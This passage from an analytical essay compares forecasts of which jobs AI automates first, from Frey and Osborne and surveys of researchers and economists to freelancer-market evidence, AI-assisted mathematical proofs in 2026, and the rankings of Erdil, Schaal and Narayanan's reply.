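Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" runs until 2033, so some of their forecasts could still come true. Several of their forecasts for clerical jobs look accurate so far. They gave bank tellers a 0.98 probability of automation, and the number of teller jobs has since fallen considerably. The number of customer service representatives in the United States dropped by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, according to Gizmodo. But one year's fall doesn't establish that AI was the cause, and Frey and Osborne had placed customer service in the slow middle group, with a probability of 0.55.

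Frey and Osborne also expected low-paid work to suffer most, which would end the polarisation that Goos and Manning had found. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) report that the American labour market has stopped polarising. Employment in low-paid and middle-paid occupations has declined, growth in low-paid service jobs has stalled, and highly paid employment has grown. They regard technology as a possible cause. Frey and Osborne predicted a shift in this direction, but it can happen without a machine doing the whole job of any cook or cleaner.

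The ranking has been least accurate about creative work. AI was writing usable text and making usable pictures within ten years, well before it could replace roofers or cooks. The 2013 probabilities also poorly predict which work people now hand to AI agents.

An older forecast of offshoring, the movement of jobs to other countries, gives another reason for caution. Frey and Osborne adapted their method from studies of offshoring. In one of these, published in 2009, the economist Alan Blinder used O\*NET's job descriptions to estimate that 22 to 29% of American jobs were or would become offshorable within a decade or two. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) notes that a prominent offshoring measure flagged about a quarter of American jobs, and that most of them were still growing healthily a decade later. So a judgement about what employers could do may be sound and still be a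 bad forecast of employment.

### What AI researchers expected

Another way to estimate the order in which AI will automate jobs is to ask AI researchers for dates. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2016, 352 of them replied, 21% of those contacted. Each gave either the years by which an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, or the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and her co-authors fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Their published dates are the years when the averaged curve reaches 50%.

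Researchers expected machines to be able to do the whole job of a truck driver better and more cheaply than people by 2027, a retail salesperson by 2031 and a surgeon by 2053. They expected AI to write a New York Times bestseller by 2049. This is roughly Frey and Osborne's order, with driving and shop work early and creative work late. The researchers put their own job, AI research, later still. The survey had no question about managing people.

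Grace ran similar surveys in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was far larger, with 2,778 respondents, or 15% of those contacted. The researchers gave all but a few of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible for AI within ten years. They thought it would take 17 years before AI could install the electrical wiring in a new home, 22 before it could prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal, and 27 before it could solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems.

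Some of these forecasts can now be scored.

| Milestone | Survey | Date for a 50% chance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as fast as shop staff | 2016 | 2022 | Missed; researchers in 2023 still put it in the future |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Reached by 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2016 | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Work as a retail salesperson | 2016 | 2031 | Not yet due |
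| Wire a new home | 2023 | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Write a bestseller | 2016 | 2049 | Not yet due |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students | 2016 | 2050 | Reached by 2025 |
| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | Reached in 2026 |
| Work as a surgeon | 2016 | 2053 | Not yet due |

AI researchers expected mathematics to be automated too late and physical work too early, which is the mistake Moravec described. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry 28 years before a computer matched the best Putnam contestants. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human score was 90. In 2023, after GPT-4's release, researchers still expected machines to wire houses ten years before they solved a Millennium Prize problem. AI proved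 one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, when people were still wiring houses.

Truck driving, forecast to be automated by 2027, will be the next test. Driverless taxis were giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, but that month California barred the largest operator, Waymo, from its freeways, according to Fortune. Long-distance trucking depends on freeways, so the 2027 forecast looks early.

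A check made in 2026 can show that a forecast date of 2050 was too late, but it can't yet show that 2053 was too early for surgeons. The averages also hide wide disagreement. In 2016, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to be able to replace retail salespeople in 10 years, while those with one from North America expected it to take 20.

### All tasks by 2047, all occupations by 2116

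The surveys also asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do everything better and more cheaply than people. Some were asked about every *task* and others about every *occupation*, and the answers depended heavily on which wording they saw.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

If an occupation is a set of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the forecast dates for the two should be nearly the same. They were about 70 years apart in the 2023 survey and further apart in the earlier ones.

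Grace and colleagues don't know why, but offer several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, researchers had to consider four jobs and then name one they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem more distant. They may have pictured physical work when thinking of occupations but not when thinking of tasks. Or they may have estimated when automation would be adopted, although the instructions were to consider only when it would be feasible.

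People may also see an occupation as more than its listed tasks, since someone has to notice what needs doing and coordinate the work. That would explain some of the gap, but hardly 70 years of it, because noticing and coordinating are tasks too.

Other changes of wording also had large effects. In 2023, the combined forecast for when machines would have a 50% chance of doing all tasks was 17 years away when researchers had to name the year, and 34 years away when they had to give probabilities for fixed years. The 2047 forecast combines both sets of answers. The researchers' ordering of jobs may be more reliable than their dates, because the wording was the same for each job, but the laundry and Putnam examples show that the order can also be wrong.

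### The jobs researchers named as last

The occupations that researchers named as likely to be among the last bear directly on creative work and leadership. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into O\*NET's job families. These were the five most common:

| Job family | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
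| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

Management is on the list, but nearly twice as many researchers named a job in computing or mathematics, and the arts come fifth. Scientists and mathematicians also produce new ideas, so the result puts creative work in the broad sense nearer the end than the work of artists and writers. The counts are a rough guide, because each person named a single example and the job families differ in size. The management category also includes far more people than just chief executives.

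AI researchers also had a reason to think of their own field, which they know best and may overrate. In the 2016 survey, which included a direct question about their job, they expected it to be automated much later than surgery. Those who had studied in Europe expected it to take 80 years before AI researchers could be replaced, compared with 46 for surgeons. The figures were 124 and 41 years among those who had studied in North America, and 109 and 31 among those who had studied in Asia.

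A serious argument for that order is that an AI able to do AI research might soon learn to do everything else, which would put researchers' jobs among the last to go almost by definition. But the argument assumes that AI research needs abilities other jobs don't, and machines have made quick progress in AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work the month before.

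### What economists expect by 2030

Economists surveyed in late 2025 and early 2026 gave yet another order. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists alongside AI specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They divided all occupations into 43 groups. Each respondent ranked ten of these groups by expected change in employment between 2025 and 2030, and marked which ones they expected to grow or shrink.

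Economists expected the strongest growth in personal service, personal care, the health professions and the armed forces. They expected the sharpest declines among keyboard clerks and other clerical staff, machine operators and assemblers. HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* adds customer service clerks to the jobs that most economists expected to shrink. Economists were more evenly divided on white-collar occupations, but expected most manual trades to shrink.

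The economists placed clerks and assemblers where Frey and Osborne would have, but not personal service workers. In the international classification that Karger and colleagues used, this group includes cooks, waiters and hairdressers, and Frey and Osborne had given restaurant cooks 0.96 and waiters 0.94. The results differ partly because the economists were forecasting employment. A robot that could cook would threaten restaurant jobs only if restaurants bought it, and an ageing, richer population may want more meals out and more care whatever robots can do.

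Karger and colleagues also asked economists for a ranking that assumed rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and can write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, and assuming it hardly changed their ranking. Their ranking also showed no relationship with the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, so they were not simply assuming that the jobs AI can help with most will shrink first. However, the sample was small. The 69 economists judged ten groups each, so only about 16 people assessed any one group.

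Rapid progress made more difference to the forecasts for 2050. If progress was rapid, economists expected care and service jobs to grow from 46% of the labour force in 2025 to 57%. They expected skilled trades and industrial jobs to fall from 13% to 8%, and white-collar work to stay at about 20%. The AI specialists expected the white-collar share to fall to 18%, and the superforecasters expected it to fall to 16%.

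This evidence doesn't show whether chief executives' jobs are unusually hard to automate, because the classification groups them with legislators and senior officials. Voters will presumably keep electing people to parliament however good the software gets.

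## Creative work since 2022: reached early, but unevenly

Generative models, which produce text, pictures and music, got past Frey and Osborne's creativity bottleneck by learning from examples what programmers had been unable to write as rules.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of writing. Predicting the next line of a detective story depends on plot and tone, so the model becomes sensitive to both without anyone labelling them. Most image generators learn by restoring captioned pictures that engineers have covered in random noise. A generator that does this well can also turn pure noise and a new caption into a new picture.

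These examples include bad writing and bad pictures. To teach a model what people prefer, developers show raters two outputs for the same request and ask which is better. They then fit a second model, called a reward model, which gives each output a score *r*. The scores are chosen to match the raters' choices as closely as possible under this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

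If two poems have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either. If one scores two points higher, the rater prefers it about 88% of the time. Developers then adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did this with about 40 contractors, who never had to define a good answer. Raters preferred the resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size.

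A model trained this way mostly learns the taste its raters share, so it tends to favour something most of them quite like over something a few of them love. This probably matters much more for a novel than for a product description.

### Blind tests and the effect of a label

Most people can't reliably tell AI's creative work from people's. In *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a well-known poet and five by ChatGPT in that poet's style. Participants identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, people rated the AI poems higher on most qualities, including beauty and rhythm, but they rated any poem lower if they had been told it was by AI. Porter and Machery suspect that readers liked the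 AI poems because they were easier to understand. Few of the participants read much poetry, so critics might have judged differently.

Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked expert readers to compare AI and human writing in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). Several AI models and graduates of writing programmes imitated 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. When the models had only instructions and samples, the experts strongly preferred the human passages. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author, and the experts preferred the AI passages for both style and quality. The passages were too short to test whether AI can write a coherent novel.

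*How Did You Do on the AI Art Turing Test?* (2024) reports an informal test by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which about 11,000 readers sorted 50 pictures into human and AI work. Alexander had left out AI pictures with obvious faults, and the median score was 60%. In 2025 the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos played two AI songs and one human song to 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97% failed to tell them apart.

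AI labels lower people's ratings of pictures as well as poems. In *Bias Against AI Art Can Enhance Perceptions of Human Creativity* (2023), Horton, White and Iyengar showed people the same pictures with different labels. People thought a picture was less creative and worth less money when it was labeled as AI-made. This bias protects artists only where buyers know and care who made the work, and few people ask who drew the picture in a banner advertisement.

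### Better stories, more alike

*Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an experiment in which about 300 people wrote eight-sentence stories, some alone and others with the option of asking GPT-4 for ideas. When writers could get up to five ideas, readers rated their stories about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness, which included how publishable a story was, than stories written alone. People who had done badly on a creativity test gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another.

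When AI makes writing more alike, a publisher choosing next year's novels loses something, but a client who needs one blog post does not, because the client will never see the thousands of others like it. The similarity should therefore help writers whose ideas differ from a model's, provided that buyers can find them among everyone else's AI-improved work.

### What happened to freelancers

Online freelance platforms give the earliest evidence about jobs, because clients there buy small pieces of work and can stop at any time. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou (2024), compared freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest platforms, in occupations that ChatGPT affected strongly with those in less affected ones, before and after its release in November 2022. According to Schaal's *A theory-based AI automation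 exposure index* (2025), writers and others in the strongly affected group lost about 2% of their orders and 5% of their pay. Freelancers in artistic occupations also lost work and earnings after the release of image generators.

These losses were small. *From Producing to Validating* (2026), summarizing the research, reports that experienced, top-rated freelancers did no better than others and may have done worse. This counts against the view that AI will take only the cheapest creative work.

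Other researchers looked at client demand and found larger falls. Demirci and colleagues (2025) found that posts for writing and coding jobs prone to automation fell 21% relative to manual-intensive jobs within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Posts for image creation fell 17% after image generators arrived, according to *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh. Teutloff and colleagues (2025) estimated that demand for writing, translation and similar work fell 20 to 50% below its expected trend. The fall was sharpest for short jobs, as *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) also reports.

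The evidence on images is less consistent. Jing Liu and colleagues (2023), also using Upwork, found that jobs and clients fell in writing and coding but not in image work. They thought image tools were still too narrow, according to *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026). Both results could be right, because the studies used different periods and comparisons, and image generators improved quickly in those years.

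Early gains from AI may also be temporary. Qiao and colleagues (2024) compared translators with web developers from May 2022 to October 2023, and found that translators lost work after ChatGPT's release while developers gained it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) attributes this difference to AI replacing language work but complementing technical work. Qiao and colleagues proposed that improvements in AI help an occupation until the AI passes an inflection point, and harm the occupation afterwards.

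Newer figures are consistent with that. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), by Chin, Kala and colleagues at OpenAI and Upwork, found that web development lost more of its share of Upwork posts than any other category between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Some of that demand may have moved to mobile development, which gained the most. The paper also classifies more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations by the kind of work involved. The table gives its results for four creative categories, with the change in share converted to a percentage.

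| Category | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Change in Upwork share over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 14.5% | 1.3% | Down 31% |
| Art and illustration | 5.9% | 1.1% | Down 11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 2.3% | 10.5% | Down 1% |
| Video and animation | 1.0% | 10.0% | Up 16% |

The more people use ChatGPT for a kind of creative work in this table, the more that work's share of freelance posts has fallen, probably because clients now write their own blog posts and marketing copy. The number of content writing posts also fell more than twice as fast as the number of posts on Upwork overall from early 2023 to early 2025.

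The pattern is weaker across all 63 categories that Chin and colleagues matched. In 43 of them, heavy ChatGPT use went with a falling share or light use with a rising one, but the other 20 did not fit. The comparison is also only descriptive, and it covers only ChatGPT, so it misses clients who use specialised image or video tools. Video could be where web development was in 2023, when AI made freelancers more useful but clients still needed them.

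### Translators, illustrators, musicians and voice actors

Translators were losing work to machines well before ChatGPT. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Frey, who co-authored the 2013 ranking, and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American local labour markets with higher and lower use of Google Translate. They estimated that without machine translation, the country would have added about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023.

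In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. 43% of translators and 37% of illustrators said it had reduced their income. About 800 members replied. People who have lost work have more reason to answer such a survey, so these percentages may be too high for the professions as a whole.

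CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties, predicted in 2024 that AI would put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. This forecast is often quoted, but CISAC represents the people who would lose the money. By late 2025, listeners had not yet moved to AI music in large numbers. The streaming service Deezer was then receiving about 50,000 fully AI-made songs a day, more than a third of all new uploads, but these accounted for only about 0.5% of listening. Deezer judged that up to 70% of that listening was fraudulent, with software playing the songs to collect royalties.

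Voice actors face a more direct substitute, because AI can use one recording of a voice to read any number of scripts. In May 2025 the audiobook company Audible offered publishers more than 100 AI voices. Lost jobs are hard to count because narrators never hear about the minor titles that publishers would otherwise have hired them to read.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Mathematics tests whether machines can be original more clearly than art does, because a proof is either correct or not, and mathematicians largely agree on which open problems matter. AI solved several famous problems in 2026, with varying amounts of human help.

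| Result | What people supplied | What AI supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture, May | The conjecture, and a paper explaining the disproof | The disproof |
| Navier–Stokes problem, September | The problem, and an approach called forcing | The solution |
| Local smoothing conjecture, October | The conjecture, and a proof in two dimensions | A proof in every dimension |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | The problem, the starting ideas and a simpler case to copy | Much of the argument |

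Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The OpenAI model that disproved it was general-purpose. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem, which was one of a collection used as a test. People contributed more to the work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Scientific American reported that the AI used an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

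In 1991, Christopher Sogge conjectured that however sharply a wave focuses, the focus is so brief that the wave is far less concentrated at a typical moment. Guth, Wang and Zhang proved this "local smoothing conjecture" in two dimensions in 2019, and OpenAI's model proved the remaining cases on 18 October 2026. The key step was a new auxiliary equation, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (Yang, 2026). The model therefore did more than apply a known method to a larger case.

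Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of combining two ideas in a simplified setting, then steering the work towards a comparable setting for the real problem. From there, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

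Alpöge gives one example of Claude's contribution. The mathematician Sergei Stepanov's proof of an easier version of the hypothesis relies on multiplicity, which is roughly how many times a function equals zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute by repeating an operation called a theta lift, with each repetition imitating some multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain of √X theta lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, or a thousand lifts for the first million numbers. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

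Alpöge calls the proof a descendant of Stepanov's, so it may only recombine existing ideas, but much human mathematics does that too. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like this one because solving them should take either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes his remark and adds that mathematicians can't yet tell what new ideas the proof contains. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs.

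AI has also solved many less famous problems, which suggests that the famous ones were not just lucky exceptions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October released results on 372 of them. Each took about three hours of ordinary computing on average. Only 78 were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving things. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits the papers with "clever new ideas" that people have yet to understand (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

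The proofs make it very hard to argue that machines can't be original, but they don't settle the older problem of judging value. A computer can check a proof, so a model can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works, but no program can confirm that a novel is good. People also chose the problems and still do much of the interpreting. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise the effort to understand them.

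### Copyright and union contracts

Under American law, a work with no human author has no copyright. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025 in a case brought by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who had tried to register a picture made by an AI system. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The US Copyright Office also says that writing a prompt is not enough to make someone an author, although people can protect what they add or rearrange themselves. A film studio that wants to own its characters therefore has a reason to keep people involved, but no legal reason to keep as many as before. A company that wants text for a web page may not care whether anyone can copy it.

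Copyright has made training AI models more expensive but has not stopped it. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could train models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. In Britain, the government had proposed letting AI companies use published work unless its owner opted out. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) reports that 88% of the 10,112 people and organisations who answered the government's online consultation wanted companies to need a licence in every case, and only 3% supported the government's plan. It also cites a survey by the software company Adobe, in which 86% of 16,000 creators said they used generative AI. Many creators evidently want to use the tools and also to be paid for the work that trained them.

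Unions have won more specific limits. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that barred studios from giving AI a writing credit or making writers use it. Writers could still choose to use AI. Actors gained the right to consent and be paid when a studio makes a digital copy of them. Video game performers, many of them voice actors, won similar terms in July 2025 after a strike of almost a year.

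These contracts bind only the companies that sign them, and freelance illustrators and translators usually have no union contract. The contracts also work best when AI copies an identifiable person. In September 2025, Particle6 presented Tilly Norwood, an entirely synthetic actress, in Zurich and said that talent agencies were interested. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA replied that Norwood was "not an actor" but the output of a program trained on the work of countless performers. None of those performers could easily show that the character was a copy of them.

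### Four kinds of creative work

Whether creative work is automated late depends largely on what the buyer is paying for. The claim that it comes last has failed for commissioned production such as marketing copy, stock illustration and routine translation, where the buyer wants a usable result and seldom cares who made it. AI could do much of this work by 2023, clients adopted it within months, and freelancers lost orders soon after. Work that involves delivering something finished has lasted better. Among Upwork posts that ask for AI skills or tools, Chin and colleagues found a growing share of tasks such as producing a video or running a social media campaign, and a shrinking share of AI-written content.

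Work sold on its author's name is different, because readers of a favourite novelist want that person's next book. Technical limits offer these authors little protection, since AI can already imitate a famous style in short passages, but they are protected because people value work less when it is labelled as AI-made. The claim that creative work is automated late therefore holds up fairly well for authors with a following, but few have one. A 2022 survey for the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society found that British professional authors earned a median of £7,000 a year from writing. Many therefore depend on other work, and if that is copywriting or translation, AI can end their careers as novelists by replacing it, even if nobody wants to read a novel by AI.

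Of all creative work, live performance has the best case for being automated late. djbinder (2026) points out in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that professional Go players still compete with each other, although machines beat them all, because Go is a contest between people. A concert is more like a Go match than a theorem, which needs proving only once. Audiences will sometimes accept a substitute. Since 2022 they have filled a London arena to watch digital versions of ABBA, but a live band plays at those shows and the singers' own movements guided the animation. Performers in recordings are less safe than those on stage, because a listener at home cannot see whether anyone is singing.

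Creative direction means deciding what to make and choosing among the results. Woodbridge and O'Hare, who work in the industry, argue that as AI makes execution cheap, only taste and intent will still have commercial value. The Riemann proof gives their view some support, since Alpöge chose the path that Claude then followed. But models also learn judgement, and a reward model does nothing except choose between results. Part of a director's job is recognising that an unplanned result is worth keeping. Earlier in 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a different new result about the same mathematics and recommended that a number theorist check it.

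Creative work may also employ fewer people even if humans still direct it. An art director who once briefed five illustrators can now use AI to generate fifty drafts alone. Unless clients want several times as many pictures, most of those illustrators cannot become directors, and junior illustrators lose the commissions on which they would have learned to direct.

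## Rankings since 2023 that put office and research work first

Frey and Osborne put roofers, cooks and truck drivers near the front of the order, and writers and mathematicians near the back. Most rankings since the release of ChatGPT do the opposite and place desk work before manual work, but they differ on where managers fall.

### Would a language model halve the time?

The order had begun to change before ChatGPT. The economist Michael Webb compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to see which tasks inventors were trying to automate. According to Schaal, he found that AI, unlike earlier automation, was aimed mainly at highly skilled tasks. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans linked AI's progress on standard tests to the occupations that rely on the abilities involved. The two methods agree poorly, with a correlation of only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement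 and 0 is none.

In 2023 Eloundou and colleagues used a more concrete test. Raters labelled a task E1 if ChatGPT alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, E2 if that would need extra software built on the model, and E0 otherwise. The main score for an occupation is

exposure = share of E1 tasks + ½ × share of E2 tasks

A job with four E1 tasks, four E2 tasks and two E0 tasks scores 60%. Human raters gave writers and authors 82.5%, and interpreters and translators 82.4%. GPT-4, acting as a rater, gave mathematicians 100%. In the human ratings, jobs that people enter through an apprenticeship averaged 4% exposure, and jobs that usually need a bachelor's degree averaged 47%.

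The old order reversed only in part. Occupations with a lot of routine office work had higher exposure, so clerks stayed near the front. Exposure was lower in occupations with a lot of routine manual work, so cooks and roofers moved to the back.

The scores are less reliable for managers than for translators because managers spend much of their time on tasks that raters found hard to score. These include meetings and negotiations, where AI would help only if several people changed their habits, and decisions and counselling, where rules or customs call for a human.

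Eloundou and colleagues also found that occupations needing scientific skills and critical thinking were less exposed, and those needing programming and writing were more exposed. This described the language models of 2023 reasonably well, but was a poor predictor of what later models could do.

### Erdil's argument from the genome

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (December 2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to predict the order of automation from how the brain evolved. Erdil accepted Moravec's 1988 observation but revised the explanation for it.

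The human brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells. Storing the strength of each one in one byte would take 100 terabytes. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, which is 250,000 times less, and plants share a good part of it. Genes therefore can't specify each connection. They have room only for the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, so each person has to learn the rest.

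Erdil then estimates how much computation that learning takes. The brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and people live about a billion seconds by age 30, for a total of 10²³ to 10²⁵ calculations. By 2024 the leading AI systems used at least that much computation in training, and far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime. If they had also learned as efficiently as people, they would have been better than people at everything. They weren't, so the brain must have better learning methods for some tasks.

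Moravec had already argued that evolution had far longer to refine seeing and moving than abstract reasoning. Erdil adds that for evolution to refine a skill highly, improving it must also have brought a large benefit. Communication is old too, but an animal gains little from being good at it when its companions are bad at it, so there was little pressure to improve.

Nobody can directly measure how strongly evolution has optimized a skill, so Erdil suggests looking at how much people differ in it. Long selection leaves people much alike. No one has a metabolism ten times as efficient as anyone else's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. People tend to call a task hard when the best are far better than the rest, and easy when everyone can do it. If Erdil is right, AI will automate a task early if people with the same training differ widely in how well they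 do it, provided there is enough data to learn from.

| Work that Erdil expected AI to reach early | Reason | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics, science and AI research | Recent skill; the best researchers are far ahead of typical ones | Little good data |
| Software engineering | Recent skill; huge amounts of code to learn from | None named |
| Novels, music and digital art | Many examples; wide differences in talent | Some buyers want a human artist |
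| Parts of high-level management that can be done remotely | People are bad at running large organisations, and the best are far ahead | Law, custom and very scarce data |

Erdil expected AI to make managers much more productive but not to take over their posts. He thought there were strong social and legal reasons for people to keep those posts, and that the shortage of data would be especially severe for management. He expected AI to automate the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later than any of the work in the table.

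Erdil's forecast about research has been very accurate. Less than two years later, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Events in software have also matched his forecast. His forecast about art deserves less credit, because clients were already giving copywriters' and illustrators' work to AI when he made it.

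In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Erdil criticised forecasters who assume that future AI will be a better version of present AI. As an example, he reprinted the computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which doesn't mention programming, mathematics or image generation. Erdil thought Eloundou and colleagues had made a similar mistake about science, because scientific reasoning is a recent skill at which people have no special advantage, and the proofs of 2026 support his view.

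Variation in skill between people is the weakest part of the argument, as Erdil partly concedes. Tennis is a skill of perception and movement, but the best players are far better than others who have trained as long. Managers' skill is also hard to measure, because a company's results depend on its market and on luck as well as on its chief executive. Some of the apparent difference in skill between managers may therefore come from these other factors.

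### An index that puts managers first

In 2025, Jacob Schaal of the London School of Economics turned Erdil's argument into a ranking. Schaal had three AI models score about 19,000 O\*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on four criteria, with 2 meaning most automatable.

| Criterion | A task scores 2 if | Example of a 2 in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Performance variance | Trained professionals differ widely | Developing trading strategies |
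| Data abundance | Many examples exist online | Debugging software |
| Tacit knowledge | It needs very little | Typing paper forms into a spreadsheet |
| Algorithmic gap | The brain has little advantage over a neural network | Writing software documentation |

An occupation's score is the average of the four, with its core tasks counting double. The most exposed groups were management, science, and a group covering technology, engineering and mathematics. The least exposed were construction, agriculture and maintenance. This ranking is the clearest published case against the claim that management will be automated late.

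This is not very strong evidence, though. The instructions told the models that high variance suggests a task may be easier to automate, so their answers can't show whether Erdil's theory is true. Schaal acknowledges that the examples may also have anchored the answers. One described directing and coordinating the activities of a business, and told the models that social skills were "not the main part of the task".

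The ranking also depends on weighting the four scores equally. Suppose a manager's task scores 2 for variance, 1 for data, 0 for tacit knowledge and 1 for the algorithmic gap, while a clerk's scores 0, 1, 2 and 2. With equal weights, the clerk's task is more exposed, averaging 1.25 against 1. If variance counts double, the manager's task is more exposed, averaging 1.2 against 1. The theory doesn't determine which weighting is right.

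One of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, returned usable scores for only about 60% of tasks. It also rated almost every job with "technician" in the title as highly exposed, which may be why pharmacy technicians ranked among the five most exposed occupations.

The main support for Schaal's ranking is its correlation of 0.72 with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, despite very different instructions. But two rankings can agree and both be wrong, especially if language models produced both by reading the same short descriptions. When Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico repeated the halving test in 2026 with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, the models gave the same label to only 57 to 73% of tasks, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model.

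### Narayanan's reply

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects this way of forecasting. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he argues that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it seems true only because AI researchers ignore most tasks. He says they are not interested in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or share prices. They discuss only the tasks that are hard for one and easy for the other, and so they see a pattern of opposites. An earlier forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, concludes more modestly that how hard a task is for people does not closely match how hard it is for machines.

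Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, which in the 1970s could plan how to stack blocks. Such programs failed outside small worlds with fixed rules, because reasoning about real situations takes common sense. Narayanan suggests that even if reasoning evolved recently, it may depend on everything animal brains learned before it, in which case a machine can't acquire it separately. He also notes that vision was once a standard example of an ability that evolution had refined for too long for machines to match, until neural networks became much better at recognising objects around 2012. Robots could also improve unexpectedly, which would surprise people who feel safe because robots are clumsy.

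Narayanan replaces the evolutionary explanation with one based on whether a machine can check its answers. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each one immediately, but no program that writes millions of legal arguments can immediately check which are good.

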